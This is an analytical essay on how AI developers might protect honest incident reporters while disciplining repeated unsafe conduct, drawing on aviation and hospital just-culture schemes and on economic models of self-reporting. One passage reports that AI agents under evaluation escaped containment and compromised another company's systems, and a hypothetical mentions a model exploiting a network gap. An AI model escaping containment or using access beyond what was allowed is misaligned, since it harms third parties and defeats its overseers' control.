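# Protecting honest incident reporters while sanctioning repeated unsafe conduct in AI development

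## Why protecting reports and punishing unsafe conduct pull against each other

Incident reporting schemes let people who work with a hazardous technology tell their employer, or an outside body, about events that did harm or came close to it. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants have run such schemes for decades, and some AI developers now promise their staff similar channels. In all these schemes, the person best able to describe an event is often the person who caused it, and an employer who wants the description may also want to discipline whoever gives it. People are unlikely to volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for the contents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares schemes in nine industries and finds that few try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to call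 for opposite designs.

A safety incident is an event in developing, testing or running an AI system that caused harm or breached a safety control. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An honest report is one its author reasonably believes is true and complete, even if it proves mistaken. A self-reporter reports an event to which their own conduct contributed. A whistleblower discloses danger or wrongdoing in their organisation, either internally or to an outside body. The same person can be both a self-reporter and a whistleblower. Retaliation is harmful treatment of someone for making a protected report.

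### What only the people present know

The case for collecting near misses rests on two premises, which Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* before testing a new reporting method with hospital nurses. The first is that many near misses usually come before a harmful event and share its causes. The second is that first-hand witnesses can describe conditions that nobody else saw and that they may soon forget.

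Near misses are also much more common than accidents, though nobody knows by how much. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event, while *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 for each serious medical accident. The two estimates probably count different things, but such a wide range is still to be expected, because most near misses leave no trace unless someone reports them.

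Aviation's standard example is TWA Flight 514, which descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974 and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and realised it only after landing, according to NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. (ASRS is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency runs for the country's aviation regulator, the FAA.) The crew told United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. According to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the FAA also heard of the danger, but no accepted channel existed for passing the warning to other airlines. The case supports the second premise well, since the danger came to light through the crew's own account,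 but it also shows that a report can reach the regulator without preventing an accident.

Fear keeps much of this knowledge from being reported. Wei and Heim list fear of identification and reprisal among the main reasons individuals stay silent. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from discovery in lawsuits. Seferian and colleagues note that nurses fear a punitive response, and they have some grounds for this fear, because hospitals do sometimes discipline the people involved. According to AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, the FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The FAA could penalise the people it was asking to admit mistakes, so it handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, which had no such power.

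Paperwork, as well as fear, keeps people from reporting incidents. A nurse in *Fix and forget or fix and report* describes a colleague who picks up the wrong intravenous fluid, notices and puts it back. She says staff would "drown in paperwork" if they reported every such case. Removing the threat of punishment would not get that incident reported.

### What a blanket pardon would buy

If an organisation removes the fear of punishment by forgiving whatever its staff report, someone who skips a check to save an hour risks, at worst, the few minutes it takes to fill in a form. Reporting then works as insurance, which is most valuable to people who expect to act unsafely. The law firm Shackelford says some pilots think of the FAA's programme as a "get out of jail free" card, and goes on to explain the programme's limits.

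Colleagues who watch the same shortcut go unpunished several times may also come to see it as normal practice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its central idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen the seals in the booster rockets erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next approval easier. But in the paper's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. If most disasters build up this way, an organisation has less to fear from a few people who cynically file reports to avoid punishment than from a whole team that has stopped noticing the danger, and punishing individuals will do little to fix that.

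Barkett and colleagues want "no-fault" reporting for AI, modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise recommends what safety researchers call a "no blame" culture, in which investigators look first for faults in the system, but it warns against treating culture as a part that engineers can install. The term "no-fault" overstates what aviation does, since ASRS itself holds that a voluntary scheme must usually exclude criminal and intentionally unsafe acts from its protections. The aviation model is closer to what practitioners call just culture, which spares honest error but punishes recklessness and deliberate violations.

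### An engineer and a network setting

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer starts testing a new model, but the network restriction that should keep it off the internet is set incorrectly. Somebody corrects the setting before the model sends anything out, so the event is a near miss. Five variants of this case keep the same outcome but change the conduct or the report.

- Variant A: this is the engineer's first slip of the kind, and the engineer reports it.
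- Variant B: this is the third slip of the same kind, and the engineer has reported each one.
- Variant C: the engineer knowingly skipped a required check of the setting to save time, and then reports having done so.
- Variant D: the engineer skipped the check in the same way and concealed it, and a colleague finds out and reports it.
- Variant E: as in D, but the colleague who reports it had also taken part.

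Variant A is easy to decide, because if a manager punishes that engineer, few people will report their slips afterward. Variant D is nearly as easy, because the engineer made no report to protect.

B is harder because the engineer has been entirely candid, yet the danger keeps coming back. The reports alone may not show whether the engineer is careless or the settings page is badly designed. In C, the next engineer will learn to behave as in D if the sanction is harsh, or that checks are optional if there is a full pardon. In E, the developer learns of the concealment only because a participant who is partly at fault spoke up. Just-culture schemes use tests of culpability to decide how much blame each person deserves. Even once everyone agrees on the blame, they still have to settle what a promise to "protect reporters" would cover.

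### Three protections under one name

The narrowest promise is that the employer will not punish someone for reporting. The AI company xAI makes such a promise in its safety framework, which lets employees report noncompliance anonymously "with protections from retaliation", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it. Whistleblower laws also protect reporting, usually on the conditions that the disclosure concerns an appropriate topic and the person follows the established procedure, both of which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies. In variant C, such a rule would stop the developer from dismissing the engineer for filing the report, but by itself it would not stop the developer from using that report as proof to dismiss the engineer for skipping the check.

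A report-use protection removes that proof by barring anyone from using the report as evidence against its author, although an employer or regulator may still prove the conduct by other means. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a guidance circular, includes both parts of this rule. The agency will not use a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, but it will act when it learns of a violation from another source. A colleague's testimony or the test logs could therefore still be used against the engineer in C, and software companies usually have plenty of logs.

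A sanction waiver goes furthest, because it leaves the conduct itself unpunished if the person meets stated conditions. Under the FAA circular the agency may still make a finding of violation, but it imposes no fine and no suspension of a licence where

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks competence or qualification,
- no FAA enforcement action has found a violation by that person in the previous five years, and
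- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The agency reasons that filing a report indicates "a constructive attitude", which will tend to prevent future violations. Applied to the AI developer, these conditions would cover variant A and exclude C, where the engineer acted deliberately. They would also cover B if the regulator never learned of the first two slips by another route, because the five-year condition counts violations found in enforcement actions, not reports filed. The third slip would then qualify as easily as the first, even though a constructive attitude had already failed twice to prevent a repetition.

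European aviation law combines the three protections more tightly. Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) forbids employers to subject a reporter to any prejudice on the basis of the information supplied. This is wider than a ban on retaliation because it covers the report's contents as well as the act of filing. The article also bars the use of a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the reporter or anyone the report mentions. Subject to national criminal law, it requires member states not to start proceedings over inadvertent infringements that they know of only through a report. All these protections lapse in cases of wilful misconduct, or where manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

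That common exception matters for variant C. Under the American rule, an engineer who cut a corner on purpose loses the waiver, but the report stays out of evidence. Under the European rule, if skipping the check amounts to wilful misconduct, the engineer loses both protections and has much less reason to come forward. European law offsets this by obliging listed categories of staff to report significant events within 72 hours. According to its recitals, a person who had this duty, intentionally kept silent and then appears in someone else's report should lose protection and face penalties. This would apply to the engineer in D. The colleague in E would be protected as a reporter, unless the colleague's own part in the event was serious enough to forfeit that protection.

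Even official summaries can confuse the report with the conduct it describes. The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body* page tells aviation staff that organisations cannot sanction them "for reporting safety events, except in case of gross negligence". Taken literally, that would make reporting itself punishable whenever the reporter had been grossly negligent. The negligence deserves the sanction, but a nervous engineer could easily conclude from such wording that staying silent is safer.

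### Who knows the reporter's name

A report is confidential if the receiver knows who wrote it but hides the name from others, and anonymous if the receiver doesn't know either. ASRS reports start out confidential and become anonymous. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name, which lets NASA staff ask follow-up questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy unless the report describes an accident or a crime. The reporter can use the strip as proof for the waiver, and NASA can no longer trace the report. Shrishak (2023), whom Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote in an overview of AI incident reporting, proposed much the same for AI near misses: voluntary and confidential reports, a proof of submission, and limited immunity from fines.

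Full anonymity from the start can make reports less reliable and follow-up difficult or impossible, Wei and Heim point out, and fear of exposure persists. It also hides repetition, since three anonymous reports of a wrongly set restriction could come from one engineer who needs retraining or from three who need a better settings page. Anonymity suits a bystander better than a participant, because a bystander has no conduct of their own to explain. Wei and Heim accept it for people outside the chain of responsibility, and suggest that schemes meant for learning can take named or confidential reports from those inside it, provided the schemes add further assurances. The colleague in E would need those assurances, while the colleague in D could use either channel.

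The conflict is sharper at an AI developer than at an airline. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft descend too low, but hardly anyone outside the company can see a containment failure during an internal test, so there is less independent evidence to check a report or make up for a missing one. Wei and Heim observe that developers compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical data, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the airline programmes. Secrecy rules also overlap with safety reporting. An accurate account of the wrong network setting may contain trade secrets or help an attacker, so the employer may treat an engineer's safety report as a leak. The model may also contribute to the unsafe act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems, in what Barkett and colleagues call the Hugging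 Face incident. If the model in the example had found the gap and used it, the engineer's slip would be only part of the cause, and the engineer's share of the blame would depend partly on whether anyone had reason to expect the model to try.

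## How just culture sorts errors, risky shortcuts and recklessness

Anyone who applies just culture needs a way to tell honest error from recklessness, and many employers use tests that come from Reason (1997) and Marx (2001). Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture* gave investigators a decision tree for judging unsafe acts, and Marx's *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* gave hospital executives a guide to disciplining staff. Neither wanted a general amnesty. Reason thought workers would not find one credible, and Marx knew of no organisation, even among those professing to be "blame-free", that would leave a reckless employee unpunished.

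### Reason's decision tree

Reason intended the tree for accidents and serious incidents that nearly became accidents. Several people may have contributed to one event, so the investigator asks five questions about each unsafe act separately.

1. Did the person intend the action, and did they intend its consequences? If they intended both, the case is probably sabotage or something like it, and beyond what an employer can handle internally. Someone who did not intend the action made a slip or a lapse. Someone who intended the action but not the result made a mistake or committed a violation.
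2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? A medical reason reduces the blame without removing it. Reason's example is a co-pilot descending towards Nairobi in 1975, who misheard an altitude and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. He had been dosing himself for a tapeworm with drugs that caused drowsiness.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, the investigator also asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a sound procedure counts as a "possible reckless violation", and breaking a bad one as a "system-induced violation".
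4. Would someone else have done the same? This is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines another person from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, facing events as they looked at the time. If that person would probably have acted no differently, blame is out of place. Otherwise the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience, and only if there are none does the act become a "possible negligent error".
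5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? In Reason's view a history does not make the latest error more blameworthy, but it does call for retraining or perhaps a different job.

The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster had largely taught himself, without adequate training or supervision, so Reason classes his mistake as system-induced. Using the substitution test alone would have led to blaming him, because a properly trained colleague would have wired the signal box correctly.

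Reason estimates that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He treats malicious damage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs as wholly unacceptable. A knowing breach of a sound rule falls in between and needs careful judgement. An employer who reaches the box marked "possible reckless violation" still has to decide whether the person was reckless.

### Marx's three behaviours

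In 2001 Marx sorted conduct under four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By 2007, when the American patient-safety website PSNet published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had reduced them to three behaviours. Managers console people who make human errors, coach those whose behaviour is at-risk, and discipline those who are reckless. By 2019 he was using five behaviours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021).

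At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that someone chooses without seeing the risk, or in the belief that the risk is justified. One of Marx's examples is a nurse who skips an identity check because she knows the patient, and he said that nurse managers see such shortcuts as the biggest contributor to harm. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, explains that these habits spread because they save time immediately, any harm is remote, and colleagues admire whoever gets through the most work. Coaching means talking with the person about the risk and their reasons for taking it, and the employer also has to address those reasons. It differs from counselling, which is often the first step in a disciplinary process.

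Marx defines recklessness as disregarding a known risk, which is different from disregarding a known rule. He illustrates the difference with two cases set in a hospital blood service. In the first, a phlebotomist draws blood from a patient who complains about the bright lights. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but to spare the patient she labels them at the nurses' station, where she picks up a nurse's unlabelled tube by mistake. The patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. In the second, a technologist who is on bad terms with her supervisor avoids asking for a required second check, forges a colleague's initials and issues the blood. The blood is correct and nobody is harmed. Both women knowingly break a rule, but Marx calls only the technologist reckless, because the phlebotomist saw no serious risk in her shortcut.

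An employer that punished every knowing breach would also lose information. One American airline that Marx cites found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation. Most of these violations followed habits that had developed without workers realising how much danger they added. Marx expects that under a stricter policy, the mechanics would have reported that they were following procedure when the error occurred.

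The three-part version has no separate category for negligence, where a person is unaware of a risk they should have noticed. Marx's example is a doctor who writes 100 milligrams when he means 10. In 2001, most company policies allowed discipline for negligence. The argument for this, which Marx quotes from the notes to the American Model Penal Code, is that the threat of punishment gives people a motive to take care before they act. The opposing argument is that people can't respond to a threat about a danger they haven't noticed. Marx favours letting negligent staff report safely, and cites large falls in accidents in aviation and in industrial injury programmes. But he gives no figures, and the programmes also rewarded safe behaviour, so lighter discipline may not explain their success.

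### Why the outcome should not decide culpability

Parkland Hospital in Dallas used to give nurses points for medication errors. A harmless outcome added 5 points and a death added 70, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job for gross negligence. Marx estimates that an intoxicated nurse whose error did no harm might get 10 to 20 points, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died might get 80 or more. He argues that people can control their choices but not when they will make an error, so a scheme like this dismisses nurses for bad luck while letting dangerous ones stay.

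PSNet's *Making Just Culture Reality*, an account from a Minnesota hospital group, describes staff frustration with leaders who overlook an act until it hurts someone. The criminal law punishes a drunk driver more heavily for killing a person than for damaging property, and Marx accepts that harm should count where someone decided to cause it. Workplace discipline, however, has the narrower purpose of influencing what people choose to do before anyone knows the result.

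Severity is still useful for deciding which hazards need attention. According to Reason, British Airways rated events by how likely they were to recur and how bad a recurrence would be. These ratings measured future risk, not blame. But outcomes can also affect discipline by determining which cases are examined. Because Reason's tree applies only after an accident or a serious incident, a manager may apply it fairly to one shortcut but never examine forty others that ended well.

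### What repetition can prove

Suppose that 20 equally careful engineers each set a network restriction 50 times a year, on a page so confusing that anyone gets it wrong one time in 50. Each engineer has about an 8 per cent chance of making three or more errors in the year, and the chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is about 80 per cent. A manager who dismisses that engineer has punished bad luck, and the page will probably lead to another "repeat offender" the following year. An engineer who does the task more often will make errors more often, so a fair comparison needs the number of attempts as well as the number of errors.

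Marx gives the example of cars. If manufacturers could put the accelerator, brake and clutch in any order, drivers under stress would fall back on their old habits and crash. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) gives an example from surgery. An anaesthetist reached into a drawer where two vials with yellow labels and caps lay side by side, and gave more of a paralysing drug instead of the drug that reverses it. The patient was unharmed. When he told his colleagues, he learned that the same thing had happened to them and that they all knew of the danger, but none had spoken out. Separate records for each anaesthetist might have shown only a single slip, so finding the pattern would have required a record of incidents involving the drawer.

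Sometimes the cause does lie with the individual. Marx mentions trauma and distraction, including the stress that follows a first error and can make another more likely. His remedies are retraining, help with the stress or a more suitable job, and he insists that none of them is a punishment. Reason observes that some people are consistently more absent-minded than others, a trait unrelated to ability but unhelpful in a pilot. Both therefore let an employer move someone off a dangerous task without finding fault, though the engineer may still experience the move as a punishment. If people lose a role they value after a third honest report, the next engineer has a reason to stop reporting after two, so an employer that reassigns someone on these grounds would do well to protect their pay and standing.

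Later guides differ on how to handle repeated slips. Under the *Just Culture Guide* (2017) of Los Angeles County's mental health department, a manager adds counselling or remedial action when someone has a history of similar errors, and may come to treat repeated error as at-risk behaviour. That risks treating a slip as a choice only because it has happened before. UMMS (2020), a hospital system in Maryland, uses a better test, in which managers ask whether the person's own choices are making errors more likely. An engineer doesn't choose to misread a settings page, but can choose to work through the night before a test or to ignore a checklist that the team introduced after the first slip.

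Repetition matters more when the person chose the shortcut. After good coaching, they can no longer claim that they weren't warned of the danger, although they may still sincerely believe the risk was worth taking. In the 2007 interview, Marx was asked about a nurse who keeps skipping an identity check despite counselling. He replied that some rule violations are the right thing to do and that the local culture ultimately determines what counts as reckless, but he did not say how many chances the nurse should get.

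His definitions suggest that before an employer treats repeated conduct as reckless, it should be able to show that it explained this particular danger to the person and dealt with whatever made the shortcut attractive. It should also be able to show that the person was able to do the task properly, understood that the risk was serious and unjustified, and took it again anyway. If the deadline that led an engineer to skip a check is still in force, the second skip is partly the manager's doing. The UMMS chart allows for this by having managers ask whether the system is contributing to repeated at-risk behaviour.

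### The engineer's case under both schemes

The variants of the network-restriction case show where the schemes differ. Every variant ends in the same near miss, so a purely outcome-based policy would treat them alike.

| Variant | Reason's tree | Marx's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A: first slip, reported | Blameless error | Console |
| B: third similar slip, all reported | Blameless error with retraining or counselling, if a peer would probably have slipped too | Look for causes in the task and the person; change either without punishment |
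| C: required check knowingly skipped, then reported | Possible reckless violation if the check was sound; system-induced violation if it was not | Coach if the engineer thought the risk small or justified; discipline if they knew it was serious and unjustifiable |
| D: same skip, concealed | Same as C for the skip; no branch for the concealment | Same as C for the skip; discipline possible for the concealment |

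As variant B shows, the tree oddly has the investigator ask about history only when the person has passed the substitution test. A blameless engineer can therefore be sent for retraining because of their history, but history doesn't affect how someone who keeps breaking sound rules is classified. Reason discusses habitual rule-benders in the surrounding text, where he favours punishing the few whose acts are egregious and defends justified dismissal. Front-line staff know who these people are, lose confidence in the disciplinary system when nothing happens to them, and may be their most likely victims. He also warns that delayed punishment breeds resentment and generally fails to improve behaviour.

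The tree and Marx disagree most about C. Suppose the check takes five minutes and works well, and the engineer skipped it because they sincerely believed the restriction was always on by default. Under the tree, this is a possible reckless violation because the procedure was sound. Marx would class it as at-risk behaviour and coach the engineer. Now suppose the check takes an hour and usually fails for irrelevant reasons, but the engineer knew that this model had tried to reach the internet before. Under the tree, this is a system-induced violation, whereas Marx would ask whether saving an hour justified such a serious risk, and could well conclude that it did not.

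A careful investigator would narrow this gap, since Reason says that a deliberate breach of a good procedure raises the question of whether the person was reckless in the legal sense. The two approaches still rely on different evidence. An employer can test whether a check works, but it depends heavily on the engineer to learn what the engineer believed. Relying on the engineer's account makes Marx's approach fairer to a candid self-reporter but easier for a good liar to exploit. Marx expects staff to report their own rule-breaking last, after broken equipment, other people's errors and their own slips. An employer that receives a report like the one in C has therefore already earned some trust, which a harsh response could easily destroy.

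The engineer in D skipped the same check as the one in C, so the skip gets the same label. The tree covers only acts that contributed to the event, which excludes the later concealment. Marx, by contrast, calls the failure to report an error "the greatest evil of all". He also commends an airline policy that makes failure to report a ground for discipline, alongside violence and recklessness. Under that policy, managers consider whether a person reported as required, which would give the engineer in C some credit even if the skip was reckless. The concealment in D may be evidence that the engineer knew the risk was serious, but someone who merely feared a punitive manager would have done the same.

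### Who draws the line

Dekker, a safety researcher, disputes that a clear line is enough. He argues that people assign culpability afterwards through how they describe an act, rather than finding it in the act itself, and that other descriptions would lead to other remedies. His example is a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. One could also attribute the deaths to a failure to check doctors who move between countries, a lack of regular skills tests for surgeons, or a hospital that gave him medical students in place of regular junior staff.

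He argues that each question in Reason's tree requires a further judgement. Workers constantly adapt written procedures to conditions the procedures do not fit, so calling an adaptation a "violation" already assumes that the rule was right. Training that one assessor calls deficient may be normal for the industry. Even under a promise to prosecute only gross negligence, the state decides which negligence counts as gross.

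This is a good argument against treating the tree as a measuring instrument, but a weaker one against using it at all. Dekker accepts that people have to make such judgements. Some descriptions also fit the facts better than others, and it would be hard to present the technologist's forged initials as a sensible adaptation to working conditions. Dekker wants practitioners' peers to help decide how to treat the person involved, much as Reason suggests a "jury" of peers for the substitution test.

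Who decides matters most when the judge helped to cause the event. Dekker warns that a regulator whose oversight was poor may want to prosecute an individual to play down its own part. At an AI developer, the manager who judges the engineer may have set the deadline that made a check seem dispensable. Dekker proposes a safety department outside the management line, so that a person's direct supervisor does not have to be the first to deal with them.

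If a whole team skips the check, the substitution test clears everyone, because its members can truthfully say that they would have done the same. Marx told PSNet that everybody would call it reckless for a doctor to enter an operating theatre without scrubbing in, but that doctors on ward rounds probably follow hand-hygiene standards only about half the time and keep their privileges. AI developers have had less time than hospitals to settle their norms, so "what a reasonable peer would do" may mean only what a hurried team did last month. It is fair to clear the individual, but the employer then has to announce a stricter rule and enforce it from that point on. Marx warned that staff will call the employer's bluff if it announces the rule and does nothing.

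Managers and peers are both prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as predictable. The substitution test is meant to counter this by having assessors consider how things looked at the time, but assessors who know that a model nearly reached the internet cannot easily set that knowledge aside. An employer could at least remove the most obvious source of bias by giving them an account that stops before the outcome.

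Assessors also classify the same conduct differently. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, 449 health professionals, managers and members of the public watched filmed scenes and sorted the behaviour into honest error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness. Only 48.4 per cent of their 2,610 usable answers matched the researchers' predetermined classification, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. They chose at-risk behaviour 40.5 per cent of the time. Participants may have agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, and they were a convenience sample, not a trained panel. Even so, a dismissal should not depend on one manager's choice of category. Marx also surveyed hospital staff and found that their views of accountability differed radically depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had failed to wash their hands.

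Center for Patient Safety's *What's New in Just Culture* (2024) summarises Dekker's conclusion from such problems, that a culpability algorithm is inherently unfair unless people apply it perfectly, which they will not. That standard would also rule out every other way of deciding who deserves discipline. The useful comparison is with managers who have no scheme, and the 48.4 per cent figure cannot show which approach is fairer.

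### Restorative practice and blameless review

In the third edition of his book, Dekker calls it retributive to ask which rule someone broke, whether they crossed a line and what the consequences should be. The restorative alternative is to ask who was harmed, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. He had made much of this case in a 2008 paper, arguing that blame makes people give fewer accounts of what happened, so an employer gets more accountability by involving them in repairing the system. He would abolish financial and professional penalties, such as suspension, after an incident. In the title of a 2022 paper, Turner, Dekker and colleagues claim that restorative just culture improves the inclusion of those affected, the experience of staff involved in incidents and the quality of recommendations. These gains are worthwhile, but they don't include a reduction in repeated unsafe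 conduct.

Many software companies take a similar position in the blameless reviews they hold after an outage. The engineers reconstruct what happened, assume that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and agree on changes to tools and procedures. The method suits software because a team can sometimes make it nearly impossible to repeat an error, for example by preventing a test from starting until the network restriction is on.

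For variant B, this may work better than either culpability scheme. Reviews of the three wrong settings would all lead the team back to the same page, and nobody would first have to decide whether the engineer was careless. The case becomes harder if the engineer keeps making slips after the team has fixed the page and colleagues have stopped. Someone then has to decide whether the engineer should keep doing the task. Making that decision in the review meeting would break the promise not to judge individuals there, but a manager can make it elsewhere, using the non-punitive options Marx describes.

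Good faith is harder to assume in variants C and D. Reviewers in a blameless process can discover that the engineer skipped the check because it was slow, and the team can make it faster. If the engineer keeps skipping it, or hides doing so, the reviewers can only add barriers. Barriers are worth having, and ECRI points out that stronger systems can curb even drug theft by hospital staff. But an engineer with permission to change a barrier can often get round it. Dekker concedes that system improvements can't reach every choice people make at work, and that individuals remain responsible for those choices. He would motivate people by giving them more influence over their working conditions. His 2008 paper doesn't cover someone who has that influence and keeps taking the same risk.

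An employer that uses blameless reviews still needs a disciplinary rule for the rare case of recklessness. If Marx is right that every organisation punishes recklessness in the end, a "blameless" company already has such a rule, even if it is unwritten. Staff who learn of the rule only when a colleague is fired will be more guarded at the next review. Dekker recommends telling people in advance what usually happens after an incident and who they must speak to. The company could also limit how it uses what engineers say in a review, as it might with incident reports.

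## What incentive models say about leniency for people who report themselves

An employer that limits how it uses reports still has to decide how lenient to be with the people who file them. Economists have studied this choice since the 1990s, mostly for polluting firms and price-fixing cartels, by working out what a purely self-interested person would do under each rule. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, built a model that much of the later work extends. They wrote mainly about public regulators but noted that an employer could also treat staff who admit to drug use or petty theft more leniently than staff it catches.

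Incentive models are useful because they show which rules leave engineers better off staying silent about a wrong setting than reporting it, even though few engineers make that decision by multiplying probabilities. An employer with such a rule depends entirely on its staff's conscience for reports.

### What a report costs the person who makes it

Four quantities describe the choice:

- p is the chance that the employer detects the act if nobody reports it.
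- F is the sanction if the employer detects it.
- s is the sanction for a person who reports their own act.
- c is the personal cost of reporting, such as paperwork, embarrassment or colleagues' resentment.

Someone who keeps quiet loses pF on average, and someone who reports loses s + c for certain. A self-interested person therefore reports only if

s + c ≤ pF.

Suppose F is 100, on whatever scale the person measures lost pay, rank or reputation, and p is 0.2. Silence then costs 20 on average. If reporting has no personal cost, the person will accept any sanction up to 20 in return for confessing. If the paperwork and embarrassment are worth 5, the limit falls to 15, and if they are worth more than 20, even a full pardon will not produce a report. (Kaplow and Shavell's own model has no c.)

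Deterrence depends on the lower of s + c and pF, because an engineer who is tempted to skip a check compares the gain with that amount. If the employer sets s equal to pF and c is zero, the engineer expects to lose 20 either way. The same people will skip the check as before the scheme existed, but the employer now hears about it. This is Kaplow and Shavell's central result. If s and c are both zero, an engineer who skips the check and then reports it loses nothing, so any shortcut that saves a little time becomes worth taking. The engineer in variant C, who knowingly skipped the check and then reported it, could have planned both steps.

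The same condition shows how much each of the three protections helps a reporter. With only a ban on retaliation, reporting can raise the expected sanction from 20 to 100, because the report itself can serve as proof. Under a report-use protection, if the report doesn't help investigators, the chance of a sanction stays at p, so the person gains nothing by reporting but still bears c. If the report shows investigators which logs to read, the person is worse off than if they had kept quiet. Someone with no other motive benefits from reporting only if the sanction is waived or reduced.

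### What the employer gets in return

Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The enforcer does not have to examine people who have already confessed, and people who dislike risk can exchange an uncertain sanction for a known one. The first gain is small when detection is rare. Suppose examining one person takes ten hours and an employer examines one person in twenty. Each confession then saves half an hour on average, but the employer has to process every confession instead of only the cases it would have caught. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the scheme saves time only if processing a case takes less than about 32 minutes.

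Safety teams mostly want reports so that they can repair faults and learn from them. Innes (1999) adds repair to the model in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*. Firms that report always repair the damage, while firms that stay silent do so only when the regulator catches them. At p = 0.05, that would leave 19 of every 20 unreported faults in place. Stafford (2008) explains in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* that a scheme can therefore be worthwhile even if it saves nothing on enforcement. At an AI developer, other teams may have copied the wrong network setting into their own tests, and one report could lead to a repair in all of them. Those repairs could justify setting s below pF and accepting some loss of deterrence.

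Lighter sanctions may also make people less careful, because people choose how carefully they work even though slips are unintentional. Suppose a second look at the settings takes an engineer 0.5 units of effort and cuts the chance of an error from 10 to 5 per cent. If the sanction for an error is as bad for the engineer as 20 units of effort, the second look saves 1 unit on average and is worth taking. If there is no sanction, it saves nothing. Stafford reports that models by Innes and by Anthony Heyes both allow for this loss of initial care. The loss is a real objection to a full pardon for slips, though engineers have other reasons not to let an untested system onto the internet, and these models leave those reasons out.

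The right discount also depends on what the employer already knows. When s equals pF, the discount for confessing is (1 − p)F. If F is 100, the discount is 95 when p is 0.05, but only 20 once investigators have found enough in the logs to raise p to 0.8. An engineer who comes forward before anyone suspects a problem should therefore get much more leniency than one who does so when investigators are close to identifying them. Kaplow and Shavell add that confessions save little where the enforcer watches everyone anyway, as traffic police do at the roadside. An AI developer that automatically monitors every test run is in a similar position, though it would still learn from reports why people acted as they did.

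### When a report also counts as a strike

Most employers punish a third offence more heavily than a first, but economists have struggled to show that they should. If the repeated act does the same harm, the simplest models give no reason for a larger sanction. *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives one reason, which is that first offences become less attractive if a conviction will make later sanctions heavier. *Repeat Offenders* (Mungan, 2010) gives another, which applies when offenders learn to evade detection. If practice cuts the probability of detection from 0.2 to 0.1, the sanction has to rise from 100 to 200 to keep the expected sanction at 20. But *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) examines four cases and finds that heavier penalties for repetition may be best in one, lighter penalties may be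 best in another, and the penalty should stay the same in the other two.

Self-reporting complicates matters further, because a person who reports creates a record that might otherwise never exist. Suppose that any recorded event, however the employer learned of it, adds D to a later sanction, and that this later sanction arrives with probability q. Reporting now costs s + qD. Silence costs p(F + qD), because the event enters the record only if the employer detects it. With c at zero, a person reports only if

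s ≤ pF − (1 − p)qD.

Suppose F is 100, q is 0.1 and D is 100, so the expected loss from a mark on the record is 10. At p = 0.2, the highest sanction a reporter will accept is 20 − 8, or 12. At p = 0.05, it is 5 − 9.5, or −4.5, so the person would do better to keep quiet even if the employer waived the sanction for the reported event entirely. Counting every event therefore discourages reporting most where the employer is least likely to find out by other means.

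It also discourages the wrong people. At p = 0.05, a free report is worth making only for someone whose q is below about 0.053, so careful engineers who expect no further trouble will report, while those who expect to slip again will not. Some people will report anyway because they think it right, and they will collect strikes that less candid colleagues avoid. The engineer in variant B, who reported three similar slips, may have no worse a history than a colleague with an empty record.

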